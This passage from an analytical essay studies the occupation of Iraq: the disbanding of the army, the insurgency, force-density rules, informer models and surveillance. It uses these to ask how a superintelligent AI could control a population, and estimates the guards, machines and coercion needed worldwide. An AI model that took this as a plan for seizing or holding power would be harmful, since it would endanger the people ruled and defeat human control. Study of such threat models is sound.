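Walter Slocombe, the CPA adviser who drafted the order, argued that it changed little because the army had already dissolved itself. He had a strong case, since whole units had dispersed before the Americans reached them and looters had wrecked many of the barracks. American field commanders answered that the soldiers had gone home to await instructions, and that brigade commanders across the country were already finding Iraqi officers and reassembling units through them. Both sides can be right, because the army no longer existed as a force in the field but could still have been recalled.

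The consequences of Order 2 are the best documented in this chain of events. Within days, former soldiers were demonstrating for their pay at the gates of the CPA's palace and at American bases. In Mosul, Iraqi police killed a protester, and riots over the next two days wounded 18 American soldiers. There is little doubt that the order caused this unrest, because the people it had harmed were protesting against it.

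An insurgency that lasted for years is harder to explain than a riot over pay. Major General David Petraeus, who commanded in Mosul, believed that the order created tens of thousands of enemies, perhaps hundreds of thousands, though he had no way to count them. Bremer soon relented and promised to pay the disbanded soldiers, yet the insurgency kept growing, so lost wages cannot be the whole explanation. Lost rank and national humiliation might account for more of it.

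The official accounts also differ on who made the decision. According to SIGIR, Slocombe drafted the order in consultation with the Pentagon, which circulated it to senior military leaders, but the National Security Council never vetted it. Secretary of State Colin Powell first heard of it the day before it took effect. *After Saddam* (Bensahel et al., 2008), another RAND study, says that officials in Washington made the decision in early May, before Bremer left for Baghdad. The U.S. Army history calls both orders "fratricidal" and says they made the situation far worse. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, conceded that he should have consulted other departments but defended Order 2, arguing that the old army was corrupt, top-heavy with generals and an instrument of oppression.

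### From guerrilla war to civil war

In the first week of April 2003, before Baghdad fell, General John Abizaid told Garner, "We're going to have a guerrilla war on our hands." Abizaid was Franks's deputy and the only senior commander in the theatre who spoke Arabic. He had been following Arab news reports and watching irregulars ambush the invading columns.

Abizaid foresaw the insurgency six weeks before Bremer signed the first of the two orders. This suggests that the orders didn't start it, though they may have made it much larger.

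Abizaid took over from Franks on 8 July, stopped the withdrawal of troops three days later, and on 16 July said that the coalition faced a classic guerrilla insurgency. More than three months had passed since his warning. If the US Government handbook on insurgency is right that an early reaction is important, these were the most valuable months of the war. This argument relies on experience in other countries, because nobody can know how the insurgents would have fared against an alert opponent in May.

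Perry and colleagues report that by June 2004 insurgents had carried out more than 13,000 attacks on coalition forces and Iraqi infrastructure, an average of about 30 a day since May 2003. By then, an overwhelming majority of Iraqis had come to see the American troops as occupiers.

The worst fighting of that first year came in April 2004, when Sunni insurgents and Shi'ite militias rose at the same time in many parts of the country. American decisions set off both revolts. The CPA had closed the newspaper of Muqtada al-Sadr, a radical Shi'ite cleric, and Marines had attacked the Sunni city of Fallujah after gunmen there killed four American contractors. But both movements had spent the previous year gathering fighters, weapons and leaders. The uprisings and the scandal over American abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib led Washington to install new commanders and a new headquarters.

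In the new team's first campaign, American forces drove insurgents out of their strongholds, which allowed Iraq to hold elections in January 2005. According to the U.S. Army history, this victory helped bring on the civil war. Many Sunnis boycotted the vote because they thought the campaign had mostly targeted them and because they feared al-Qaeda in Iraq, the jihadist group led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. The boycott left them out of the new government and the drafting of the constitution. Shi'ite Islamist parties gained control of the state's security forces and answered Zarqawi's massacres of Shi'ites in kind.

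American commanders had expected the elections to calm the country, according to Military Times's summary of the same history. They also believed that the insurgents were fighting mainly to expel foreigners, so they handed control to Iraqi forces as fast as they could. Because many Sunnis saw those forces as accomplices of the Shi'ite militias, the handover hastened the civil war.

On 22 February 2006 bombers destroyed the golden dome of a Shi'ite shrine in Samarra, and revenge killings spread across central Iraq. Many accounts date the civil war from that day, but the U.S. Army's historians argue that the power struggle began when Saddam fell and that the bombing only made coalition leaders notice it. The historians had nearly 30,000 pages of declassified documents and interviews with every American theatre commander, but they tell the story mainly from the commanders' point of view, so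 they are more reliable on what the generals failed to see than on why Iraqis were killing each other. The RAND researchers can't settle when the civil war began, because they finished their research in October 2004.

Estimates of how many Iraqis had died violently by the middle of 2006 differ by a factor of about 12. Iraq Body Count, which tallies press reports, had recorded just under 50,000 civilian deaths. A household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated about 150,000 deaths, and another, published in *The Lancet*, estimated about 600,000. SIGIR puts the number of civilians killed in the invasion itself at 7,413.

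### Ignored warnings, missing facts and conflicting interests

People warned against most of the early mistakes at the time. Planners had warned McKiernan about the collapse, engineers had estimated the cost, and events at Umm Qasr had shown what would happen to unguarded buildings. In April, Garner phoned Rumsfeld and pleaded with him not to withdraw troops. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reports that Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had dismissed both Shinseki's estimate and a 1999 Pentagon war game that supported a similar conclusion.

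Not all the warnings came true, though the ones that did are easier to remember. Officials had also prepared for mass hunger, burning oil fields and chemical attacks, and none of these happened on the scale they feared. The World Food Programme had mounted the largest relief operation in its history. In March 2003 it was hard to tell the good warnings from the bad ones, but a better reasoner might have done so, for example by noticing the contradiction about the police, which could have been found at the time.

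There were other facts that no one on the American side could have known, including that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and that Iraqi soldiers would go home instead of surrendering in units that the coalition could employ. Later the Americans did not know who was planting the bombs, and their statistics were little help. Military Times reports that commanders counted money spent, Iraqis trained and insurgents killed, when they should have been asking whether attacks were falling and residents were cooperating.

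Americans did not know some things that were common knowledge among Iraqis. Allawi says that Iraqis detested the police but had considerable respect for the army, as part of the country's identity. The CPA kept the police and abolished the army. The Americans could have learned of these attitudes by asking Iraqis, but the answer would have depended on whom they asked. Kurdish and Shi'ite leaders told the Americans that they wanted no version of Saddam's army.

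No amount of knowledge would have removed that last disagreement. Many Shi'ites and Kurds wanted a thorough purge so that the Baathists could never return, while Sunnis saw such a purge as an attack on themselves. An election would give power to the Shi'ite majority whoever organised it. Iran and Syria each sheltered and supported militants, and Zarqawi was trying to start a sectarian war. More knowledge would not have changed McKiernan's refusal to shoot looters either, since he understood the choice and was unwilling to restore order that way.

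The failures of 2003 came mostly from ignored warnings and partly from missing facts. Conflicts of interest explain much more of what went wrong in 2005 and 2006, so better planning would have helped most at the start.

### Would a better planner have prevented it?

A planner in March 2003 with the same troops and reports as McKiernan, but much better judgement, might have broadcast a curfew on the first night and put guards on the largest arms depots and a few ministries. He might also have kept paying the Iraqi soldiers and recalled some of them, judged senior Baathists case by case, and let the Iraqi leaders form their interim government. People who were there recommended nearly all of this at the time, and very little of it required information that the Americans lacked.

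If those steps would have prevented most of the insurgency, better reasoning could have helped more in the occupation than in the invasion. About 139 American troops died in the invasion. By the middle of 2008, according to CBS News, the total had reached 4,113. A planner who prevented one in twenty of the later deaths would have saved more American lives than one who prevented every American death in the invasion. This counts against the third premise of the argument about AI, that reasoning ability adds more to defeating an army than to controlling a population.

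Part of this result comes from the weakness of the Iraqi army, which left little for even a perfect general to improve. Iraq shows that a failed occupation can be badly planned, but it doesn't show that reasoning always helps more with governing than with fighting.

Sceptics reply that any foreign ruler of Iraq would have faced serious resistance. They can point to Abizaid's warning, the weapons and fighters that Saddam had spread around the country, and the paramilitaries who were still ambushing Americans when Baghdad fell. The planner's remedies would also have made enemies. Recalling the army might have reassured Sunnis but alarmed the Kurds, whom Saddam's troops had slaughtered in the 1980s. An interim government in 2003 would have relied heavily on returned exiles, and several clerics had already boycotted the first meeting to discuss one. If the U.S. Army historians are right that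 Iraqis were fighting each other for power and survival, friendlier occupiers would have removed only one grievance.

The sceptics are probably right that there would have been an insurgency even if the coalition had made good decisions in 2003. But a few thousand Baathists and foreign jihadists, facing a functioning state and an army that was still being paid, would have been a much smaller problem than the one the coalition had by 2004. It is harder to say whether good decisions would also have prevented the civil war, because that depended on whether Sunni leaders would have accepted a minority's share of power on any terms, and no one made them a serious offer before the boycott.

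The planning staff who ran the war games in February 2003 reasoned well about the collapse of the regime, but their work made almost no difference because General McKiernan did not take their advice. A superintelligence that only advised people like him might do no better. One that gave the orders would not have to persuade a general, but it would still have to deal with the Sunnis, the Shi'ites and the Kurds.

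## How many soldiers and police control requires

Better decisions in Baghdad in April 2003 would still have required soldiers to carry them out. Keeping two guards at a post day and night takes about ten people, because they work in shifts and have days off. Iraq had hundreds of arms depots to guard, as well as ministries, hospitals, pipelines and borders. Other soldiers had to patrol streets, run prisons and get the ministries working. Because a patrol in Basra does not protect people in Mosul, all of this had to happen in every town at once.

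An attacker needs to be strong in only one place at a time. Suppose 30 insurgents operate among 100 villages, and the government keeps ten guards in each. The government outnumbers the insurgents by more than 30 to one, but the insurgents can still enter any village together and outnumber its guards three to one. Matching them in every village would take 3,000 guards. If there were 200 villages, matching the same 30 insurgents would take 6,000. A mobile reserve can reduce these numbers if someone raises the alarm in time.

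James Quinlivan, who directed RAND's research centre for the U.S. Army, argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that the forces needed to protect and control people grow in proportion to the population and depend very little on the number of guerrillas. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, a British veteran of Malaya, who called it a "dangerous illusion" that each guerrilla ties down ten or twelve soldiers.

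### Force density

*Force density* is the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 residents:

force density = (soldiers + police) ÷ residents × 1,000

The count normally includes local forces as well as foreign ones. Quinlivan calculated it for a handful of operations:

| Operation | Soldiers and police | Residents | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2 |
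| India in Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 6 |
| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 7 |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Britain in Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

For comparison, the United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 residents. The Cambodian figure leaves out about 60,000 local police whom the UN supervised, and Quinlivan did not think the UN force could have controlled the population alone. The Malayan figure leaves out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000.

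Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He did not claim that all of them were successes, and he wrote that having enough forces was necessary for stability but did not guarantee it. By 2003 he had made a stronger claim in a RAND article, which *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (Belton, 2003) quotes at length. He wrote that successful strategies for controlling a population had required at least 20 per 1,000. His examples now included Bosnia and Kosovo, where NATO had begun with slightly more than that.

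Punjab doesn't fit the stronger version. India had largely put down the Sikh revolt there by the mid-1990s with fewer than a third as many men per resident as the British had in Malaya. Human rights groups accused Indian forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions during the campaign, so brutality may have partly made up for having fewer men.

The Army and Marine Corps nevertheless endorsed Quinlivan's approach in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. However, the military's joint manual of 2009 omitted the figure of 20, and the revised manuals of 2013 and 2014 contained no benchmark for troop numbers, according to Woodford's survey of the research, *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016).

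### The numbers in Iraq

Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so the rule of 20 per 1,000 implied 500,000 soldiers and police. The occupation force that September was about 150,000, or 6 per 1,000. Including the few thousand Iraqi soldiers and police who stayed at their posts after the invasion barely changes that ratio. In Baghdad in April, the Americans had about 4 per 1,000, which Quinlivan gives as the upper end of the range for policing a peaceful population. Saddam had 1.3 million soldiers and police, or 52 per 1,000, though many of them were there to fight foreign armies.

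By early 2007 there were about 132,000 American troops in Iraq, and Bush was sending some 30,000 more, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Pentagon was also counting more than 300,000 trained Iraqi soldiers and police. On paper, the combined force was close to Quinlivan's 500,000, yet Iraq was in the worst months of its civil war. Many of the Iraqis on the rolls did not turn up for duty, and some police were working with the militias, but force density includes them all.

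The 2003 figure, General Shinseki's estimate of several hundred thousand soldiers, caused the political dispute. He had based it on his service in the Balkans. A sceptical essay in The American Interest points out that he was not responsible for the war plan, and that the senator who asked him had voted against the war and wanted a figure that would show its cost. Most outside experts had guessed much lower. Two analysts at the Army War College suggested around 100,000 troops, a retired colonel 75,000, and two Brookings scholars between 100,000 and 200,000.

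Past occupations provided no clear standard either. According to the same essay, the United States had 100 soldiers per 1,000 Germans after the Second World War but only five per 1,000 Japanese, and both occupations succeeded. The German figure also depends on the date, as Quinlivan notes that the Americans soon moved to a constabulary of one for every 450 Germans, about 2 per 1,000, and that this was entirely adequate for public order. The number an occupier needs seems to depend heavily on how many people resist, which nobody could know in advance for Iraq. McGrath's *Troop Density*, a 2006 Army study of earlier campaigns, arrived at an average of about 13 per 1,000 residents, which would be 325,000 for Iraq.

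The Army's own planners had wanted close to that number. CBS News reports that planners at the headquarters in Iraq said the occupation would need 300,000 troops, and that some had asked for that many before the invasion. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, told the Senate in 2006 that there had been "clearly insufficient troops" to establish control. The U.S. Army history, as summarised by Military Times, concludes that commanders never had enough troops during the war to defeat the Sunni insurgents and the Iranian-backed Shi'ite militias at the same time. Force density also counts soldiers who stay on bases, where they add little to control of the country. The history criticises a later decision to gather American troops on large bases, which left a security vacuum around Baghdad.

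The guarded hospitals and the Oil Ministry survived the looting, so a few thousand more infantry at other buildings would very probably have saved some of them. The American Interest essay therefore goes too far when it calls any benefit from extra troops pure speculation because nobody had planned what they would do. It is more convincing about the reinforcements critics demanded during the invasion, which were mostly armoured units, because tanks are of little use for finding men who have taken off their uniforms.

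### Where the troops would have come from

The essay's best argument is about supply, since units have to rotate home. If *f* is the fraction of an army that is deployed, the time between a soldier's tours is

time at home = length of tour × (1/*f* − 1)

With a fifth of the army deployed at a time on six-month tours, soldiers get 24 months at home between tours, compared with 12 months if a third is deployed. Quinlivan calculated that, at the one-fifth rate, keeping 500,000 troops in Iraq would take a pool of 2.5 million. He thought this clearly infeasible and concluded that Iraq needed its own security forces quickly. Bremer had abolished the Iraqi army in May 2003.

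The U.S. Army, including reserves, had just over a million soldiers, of whom 340,000 were in combat units. Half of those were full-time soldiers, who were supposed to deploy one year in three, and half were National Guard members, who were supposed to deploy one year in six. At those rates, the Army could keep about 85,000 combat soldiers abroad indefinitely, 57,000 of them full-time and 28,000 from the National Guard. Government Executive's *Army troops, budget stretched to the limit* (2003) reports that the Congressional Budget Office found the Army could not keep even its actual force of 150,000 troops in Iraq past March 2004 without outside help or tours of more than a year.

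A ruler who governs from abroad has to rotate soldiers because they want to go home. Recruiting local police avoids most of this rotation, and so would using machines as guards.

### Friedman's test

Quinlivan had too few cases to show that density causes success. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tried to test this statistically. According to Woodford, Friedman started from a list of 173 insurgencies since the First World War and added his own figures for the size of each side's forces, the population and the area. He checked whether governments with more manpower won more often, measuring manpower in several ways and controlling for other differences between the wars.

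The total number of government troops did not predict who won, and neither did troops per square kilometre. Having more troops per 1,000 residents did help when Friedman counted only residents of the area where the fighting took place, but the effect was small. In his model, raising the force from 5 to 80 per 1,000 improved the chance of success by less than 15 per cent. He found no sign of a threshold at 20 per 1,000.

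Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, studied 41 cases. It associated force levels of 20 to 25 per 1,000 inhabitants with a 50 to 60 per cent chance of success, and levels above 40 with a chance above 75 per cent. But its analysts had first changed the recorded outcomes of several cases, which makes the result less persuasive. Analysts at an Army research centre put the minimum at only 2.8 per 1,000, rising with the level of violence. Others compared government forces with the number of insurgents. The Dupuy Institute, with which Woodford is associated, found that governments facing broadly popular insurgencies lost every time their advantage was five to one or less, and won three-quarters of the time when it was ten to one or more. Woodford concludes that nearly all the research links larger forces to better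 results, but that Quinlivan's threshold has little statistical support.

A government can have too few troops even if troop numbers correlate only weakly with success. Governments tend to send the most troops where the rebels are strongest, which makes troops look less useful than they are. Statistical controls only partly correct for this, because the strength of a rebellion is hard to measure. The minimum may also differ between countries. If one country needs 5 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents and another needs 40, an analysis that pools them will show a gentle slope with no jump at 20, even though each government would fail below its own minimum. Friedman's result is therefore evidence against using one number everywhere, but a government with nobody to station in half its villages still does not control them.

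### What changes if machines do the work

A camera can watch a fence or pipeline without shifts or leave, and a drone can follow a road that would otherwise need several patrols. Software can check number plates at a roadblock and keep payrolls, ration lists and tax records. These jobs take up a large share of any occupation force, and they are the easiest to automate because they are mostly watching and recording.

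Other jobs have to be done in person. When a camera detects an intruder, someone has to go and stop him. Officers search houses, make arrests, break up fights and take statements from frightened witnesses. Some of this work also depends on trust, since a widow may name her husband's killer only to a policeman she has known for years.

Suppose that 300,000 of the 500,000 people the rule implied for Iraq were guarding and watching, and that machines took over nine-tenths of that work. The ruler would still need 230,000 people, well over the number the Americans had in 2003. Even if machines did all the guarding and watching, the ruler would need 200,000. These shares are invented, but however the work is divided, the ruler needs at least enough people to do the jobs that machines cannot. The U.S. Army history found that technology could not always make up for shortages of manpower in Iraq.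 That finding concerns the equipment of 2003 to 2011, and the minimum will be lower now. Robots that could search a house and arrest someone would lower it much further, though the ruler would then need factories, electricity and repair crews to keep them running.

Better reasoning could also reduce the numbers by predicting where insurgents will strike. In the example of the hundred villages, the government needs 3,000 guards only because it does not know which village the 30 insurgents will attack. If it could predict the village, 50 soldiers with trucks might be enough. Part of the required force density therefore makes up for missing information, and a ruler who knew more could control the same population with fewer people. The rest is for ordinary police work and administration, which a country needs even when nobody is attacking it.

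### The world as an illustration

The world has about 8.2 billion people. At 20 per 1,000, controlling all of them would take 164 million soldiers and police. At the Army analysts' minimum of 2.8 it would take 23 million, and at Saddam's 52 it would take more than 400 million.

A range that wide is one reason not to rely on the calculation. Another is that the ratio comes from single countries or provinces, most of them with outside troops, and nobody knows whether it would hold for the whole world, where no troops could come from outside. People everywhere might revolt at once, or most might never resist. The ratio also assumes a ruler who wants what Quinlivan calls routine civil functions to continue. A ruler who cared only about a few ports and power stations could leave most places unguarded.

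The largest uncertainty is who the 164 million soldiers and police would be. Every country already has police, and they count toward the total if they keep working under the new ruler. The Americans had planned on this in Iraq, but most of the police left their posts.

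## Finding insurgents among civilians

A government that knew where the insurgents were would need far fewer guards. The people who could tell the government often live next door to the insurgents. In 2006 a Shi'ite sheikh in the northern Iraqi city of Tal Afar complained to the Sunnis on the city council about the fighters: "They don't pop up from the ground. Some of you know who they are." Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) quote him in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* to show that at least some civilians know what the insurgents are doing.

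Soldiers cannot tell an insurgent from a civilian until one of his neighbours informs them. A patrol may see only a man repairing a motorbike, while the family next door saw him carry artillery shells into his courtyard the night before.

### When civilians inform

Berman and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation with three players. The government wants to limit the damage from attacks at the lowest cost, and gives no weight to the welfare of residents. The rebels want to damage the government. The community wants to live as well as it can. They act in this order:

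1. Chance sets how far the community prefers rebel rule, *n*. Only the community knows the exact value.
2. The government chooses how much to spend on local services, *g*, and how much effort to put into patrols and raids, *m*. At the same time the rebels choose how much violence to attempt, *v*.
3. The community sees these choices and decides how much to tell the government, *i*, from nothing (0) to everything it knows (1).
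4. One side ends up in control of the area, and everyone receives the results.

The chance that the government ends up in control is

P(government control) = *h*(*m*) × *i*

where *h*(*m*) rises from 0 towards 1 as the government makes more effort. Because the two terms multiply, raids achieve nothing without tips, and tips achieve nothing without raids.

If the government wins control, the community gets its ordinary income *c* plus services, minus its dislike of the government: *c* + *g* − *n*. If the rebels win, the community gets no services and suffers from the fighting, which leaves it with *c* − *v*. It therefore informs when *c* + *g* − *n* is greater than *c* − *v*, or more simply when

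*g* + *v* > *n*

Suppose a village's preference for the rebels is worth 6, government services (*g*) are worth 2, and the harm from rebel violence (*v*) is 3. The village stays silent because *g* and *v* add up to 5, which is less than 6. It will talk if the government opens a clinic that raises *g* to 4, or if the rebels get careless and *v* rises to 5.

Rebels who understand that civilians can inform on them limit their violence to keep residents quiet. Better services make residents more willing to inform, so rebels have to limit their violence further. Spending on services should therefore reduce attacks, especially when officers know what residents want. The government should also spend most where it expects the most violence. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population will build clinics to get tips from residents.

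Some of the model's assumptions are strong. The basic version treats informers as anonymous, although an extended version lets rebels punish a whole community. The model also assumes that people lose their services if the rebels take over. American officers often applied that condition. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61 per cent said they would halt one if local support for the insurgents grew. But a road is hard to take back, and Berman and colleagues show that the main prediction fails if residents keep every service no matter who is in control. The model also assumes that the government can stop any attack it knows about, which fits the Americans in Iraq much better than it fits many poor states.

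### What small projects bought in Iraq

To test the model, Berman and colleagues compared attacks with reconstruction spending in Iraq's 104 districts, in half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. They used military reports of 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces. They looked mainly at spending from a fund that let American commanders pay for local projects such as water pipes and rubbish collection. This fund and two small related programmes spent about $3.1 billion on almost 30,000 projects.

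Berman and colleagues compared changes in spending and attacks within each district, allowing for trends that had already begun, and found that spending reduced violence. Districts with more spending had more attacks, but commanders spent most where they expected trouble, so comparing one district with another would not show the effect of the spending.

The effect was detectable only from 2007. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar spent per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents over half a year, or about $63,000 per attack avoided. The average over the whole period was 58.6 attacks per 100,000.

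When reinforcements arrived in early 2007, many troops moved out of large bases, and by May they occupied more than 60 small outposts in Baghdad. Berman and colleagues think the move helped officers learn what residents needed. The extra troops alone do not explain the result, which held when the researchers left out Baghdad, where most of the reinforcements went. Projects costing $50,000 or less, which local units could approve with less paperwork, reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. The rest of the reconstruction money, about 90 per cent of the total, had no such effect.

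This is good evidence that well-chosen local spending helped, but weaker evidence that it did so by producing tips, because the researchers had no data on tips. The projects could also have helped by giving people jobs, removing grievances or winning over local leaders. The jobs explanation looks the least likely, since districts with higher unemployment had fewer attacks. *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, a later paper on Afghanistan, suggests that the result may not carry over to other countries.

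The model also does not explain the largest change of the war. Violence in Sunni areas started falling in late 2006, before the new tactics spread across Iraq. Local leaders in Anbar, the mainly Sunni province west of Baghdad, had turned against foreign jihadists and begun telling the Americans what they knew. Berman and colleagues treat this as a drop in *n* that came from outside the model, so the model does not show how a ruler could cause one.

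### Selective and indiscriminate violence

*Selective violence* targets people for what they individually did, while *indiscriminate violence* targets them for where they live or which group they belong to. Kalyvas argues that selective violence generally works better for a side with some control over the population. A threat changes behaviour only if people can escape punishment by obeying. If soldiers arrest a man who hides weapons and leave his neighbour alone, the neighbour has a reason to refuse if he is asked to hide some. He has no such reason if artillery hits the whole village.

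To target only insurgents, an army needs their names, and outsiders have to get them from local people. The army also has to check the names, because an informer may be settling a quarrel over land. Armies without informers are tempted to punish everyone. Farmers in Dhuluaya, north of Baghdad, said American troops had bulldozed their fruit groves because they had not informed on insurgents. Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* repeats a journalist's account in which an officer told a local delegation, "you know who is in the resistance and you do not tell us".

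Indiscriminate violence can create enemies in two ways. Some survivors want revenge. Others join the rebels for protection, having concluded that staying at home is no safer than fighting. Insurgents sometimes attack from places they don't yet control in order to provoke reprisals there. Kalyvas's review cites at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which collective punishment provoked more insurgent violence, according to Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*

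Condra and Shapiro also studied accidental harm, using weekly figures for each Iraqi district from 2004 to early 2009 and press-based records of 59,245 civilian deaths. Insurgents attacked more often after coalition forces killed civilians, and less often after they themselves killed civilians while attacking coalition or government forces. Condra and Shapiro think residents were punishing the side responsible by giving the Americans fewer tips after coalition killings and more after insurgent killings. The response depended on local politics. Attacks did not fall after insurgent killings in Sunni areas, where insurgents were most popular, or rise after coalition killings in mixed areas. An earlier draft, Condra and Shapiro (2010), estimated that the response lasted less than four weeks.

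*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) later provided direct evidence from newly declassified counts of tips to coalition forces in Iraq. Tips fell after government forces killed civilians by accident and rose after insurgents killed them. The paper's basic estimate is about one extra tip for every five civilian casualties that insurgents caused. That confirms the direction of the effect, but the effect is too small for a ruler to rely on his enemies' mistakes for most of his information.

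Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, found a longer-lasting rise in violence after civilian casualties in Afghanistan but no similar rise in Iraq, which suggests that deaths in Afghanistan brought the insurgents recruits. According to RFE/RL, Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks.

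Persuasion may also help. Condra and Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, report that telling people their country suffers more violence than its neighbours can lower support for violent groups. A very persuasive ruler might exploit this, although lower support for insurgents does not always lead civilians to come forward with information.

### Shelling in Chechnya

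Lyall found that indiscriminate violence could reduce insurgent attacks. He studied Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, pairing each shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled and comparing attacks before and after. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Shelling that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

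The comparison works only if the Russians' choice of targets was unrelated to later attacks. Lyall had some grounds for thinking it was. Siroky and Dzutsati describe a practice called harassment and interdiction, in which Russian gunners fired at random intervals on random days without any sign of enemy movement. Good Authority's *Hangover treatments* also quotes Lyall as saying that drunken soldiers were responsible for shelling from Russia's main base. A critic at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubted that the pattern was random. If officers tended to spare villages where they expected trouble, for instance, the shelled villages would have been calmer anyway.

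Lyall offers two explanations for the fall in attacks. Heavy violence can drive out the people who feed, shelter and pay taxes to insurgents. Lighter violence can turn villagers against insurgents who cannot protect them and whose presence draws fire. Neither explanation requires anyone to like the government. But the result concerns attacks near particular villages, and a rebellion can weaken in one valley while people from that valley join it elsewhere.

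The amount of government violence may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* reports research by Yuri Zhukov, a political scientist, on 35,130 incidents of government violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. In an average locality, rebels made fewer than one attack after a month with no government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and fewer than one after a month with 250. Governments use force where rebels are already active, so these figures may exaggerate how many attacks the force caused. Still, they suggest that moderate repression can be the worst choice for a ruler.

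This limits how widely the American evidence applies. A ruler who wants working towns and willing taxpayers needs informers and has to restrain his soldiers. But a ruler who is prepared to kill or expel a large part of the population may be able to do without much of the information that informers provide, though he would have fewer people left to rule.

### Mobile phones and tips

Insurgents can use mobile phones to coordinate ambushes and set off bombs, while residents can use them to report insurgents without meeting a soldier. Insurgent groups disagreed about whether phones helped them on balance. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off their masts at night. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) reports that insurgents in Iraq spared the network and threatened companies that were slow to extend it.

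The Iraqi insurgents seem to have been mistaken. At the start of 2004, less than a tenth of Iraqis lived in areas with a mobile phone signal. Shapiro and Weidmann obtained the locations and starting dates of 2,416 masts from Zain, the largest phone company, and compared the network's growth with attacks until early 2009. An extra 1.8 masts in a district predicted about 1.1 fewer attacks the following month, a fall of 10 per cent. The statistical evidence for that figure is fairly weak, and the effect faded after about two months.

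Their second comparison is more convincing. It separates new masts that brought a signal to areas without one from those that only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell only around the masts that extended coverage. Where at least half the coverage was new, there were about 0.9 fewer attacks per fortnight, a drop of more than half from the usual level. If the company had simply predicted where violence would decline and built there, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of mast.

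Phones also let the Americans intercept calls, so the fall in violence might have had nothing to do with informers. Shapiro and Weidmann reason that intercepts mainly help to catch leaders who move around, and so should reduce violence across a district without any special effect near a new mast. Tips from residents should also reduce it close to the mast, and violence did fall there. The effect was largest in Sunni areas, where the Americans had most trouble finding informers. Both findings support the explanation based on tips, but the records that could settle the question are secret.

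A mast cost between $50,000 and $200,000. It did nothing to improve American reasoning, and the insurgents gained the same phones. The mast appears to have worked by making it safer for residents to report what they already knew. This would not necessarily work everywhere: in Africa, other researchers found slightly more conflict after phone coverage arrived, possibly because many governments there cannot act on tips.

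### The raid campaign

American special operations units in Iraq, under General Stanley McChrystal, tried to get more from the information they captured. Raiders came back with prisoners, phones, computers and papers. Early in the war, the devices and papers often waited so long for an analyst that they were useless by the time anyone examined them. McChrystal brought analysts, interrogators and raiding teams together so they could turn a captured phone into a new address within hours and sometimes raid that address the same night. Raids went from occasional to several a night.

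Simple arithmetic shows why speed made so much difference. Suppose each raid produces an average of *r* leads good enough for another raid, with *r* below 1. One tip then starts a chain of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*) raids

If *r* is 0.5, the tip leads to two raids in total. If analysts work fast enough to reach the next man before he changes his phone and moves house, *r* might rise to 0.9, and the same tip would lead to ten raids without anyone finding a new informer.

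This kind of work had some clear successes. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* notes that phone intercepts played a key role in leading American forces to Zarqawi, who was killed by an air strike in June 2006. But by the count of Berman and colleagues, attacks per resident rose in 2006 and slightly again in 2007, and fell sharply only in 2008. The raids may have kept a bad situation from getting worse, or weakened al-Qaeda in Iraq enough for Sunni leaders to risk turning on it. They overlapped with those leaders' change of sides, the extra troops and the new outposts, so it is very hard to say how much the raids contributed to the fall in attacks.

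General Peter Chiarelli, who took over day-to-day command of the army in Iraq in early 2006, was certain that killing or capturing insurgents could never exhaust the supply of angry, unemployed recruits. Districts with high unemployment had less violence, which counts against part of his reasoning, but he could still have been right that removing insurgents was not enough.

Special operations units also relied on residents for information. In early 2007 one unit helped a phone company restore service west of Fallujah, where there had been none for two years. A naval officer told Shapiro and Weidmann that local opponents of the insurgents then became far better at gathering and passing on information, which made a range of new operations possible.

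### Searching for one person in 1,250

Suppose Iraq's 25 million people included 20,000 insurgents, or one in every 1,250. An analyst builds a test from phone records, travel and family ties. It catches 99 per cent of insurgents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Even with this accuracy, most of the people it flags are innocent, because innocent people so greatly outnumber insurgents.

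| | 1% of others wrongly flagged | 0.01% of others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents flagged | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Others flagged | 249,800 | 2,498 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an insurgent | 7% | 89% |

An army that arrested everyone on the longer list would lock up a quarter of a million innocent people. To their families, this would look much like indiscriminate violence, and many relatives would stop giving tips. Nearly all the possible improvement in the test comes from reducing false alarms. Even if the test flagged every insurgent, still only 7 per cent of the people it flagged would be insurgents.

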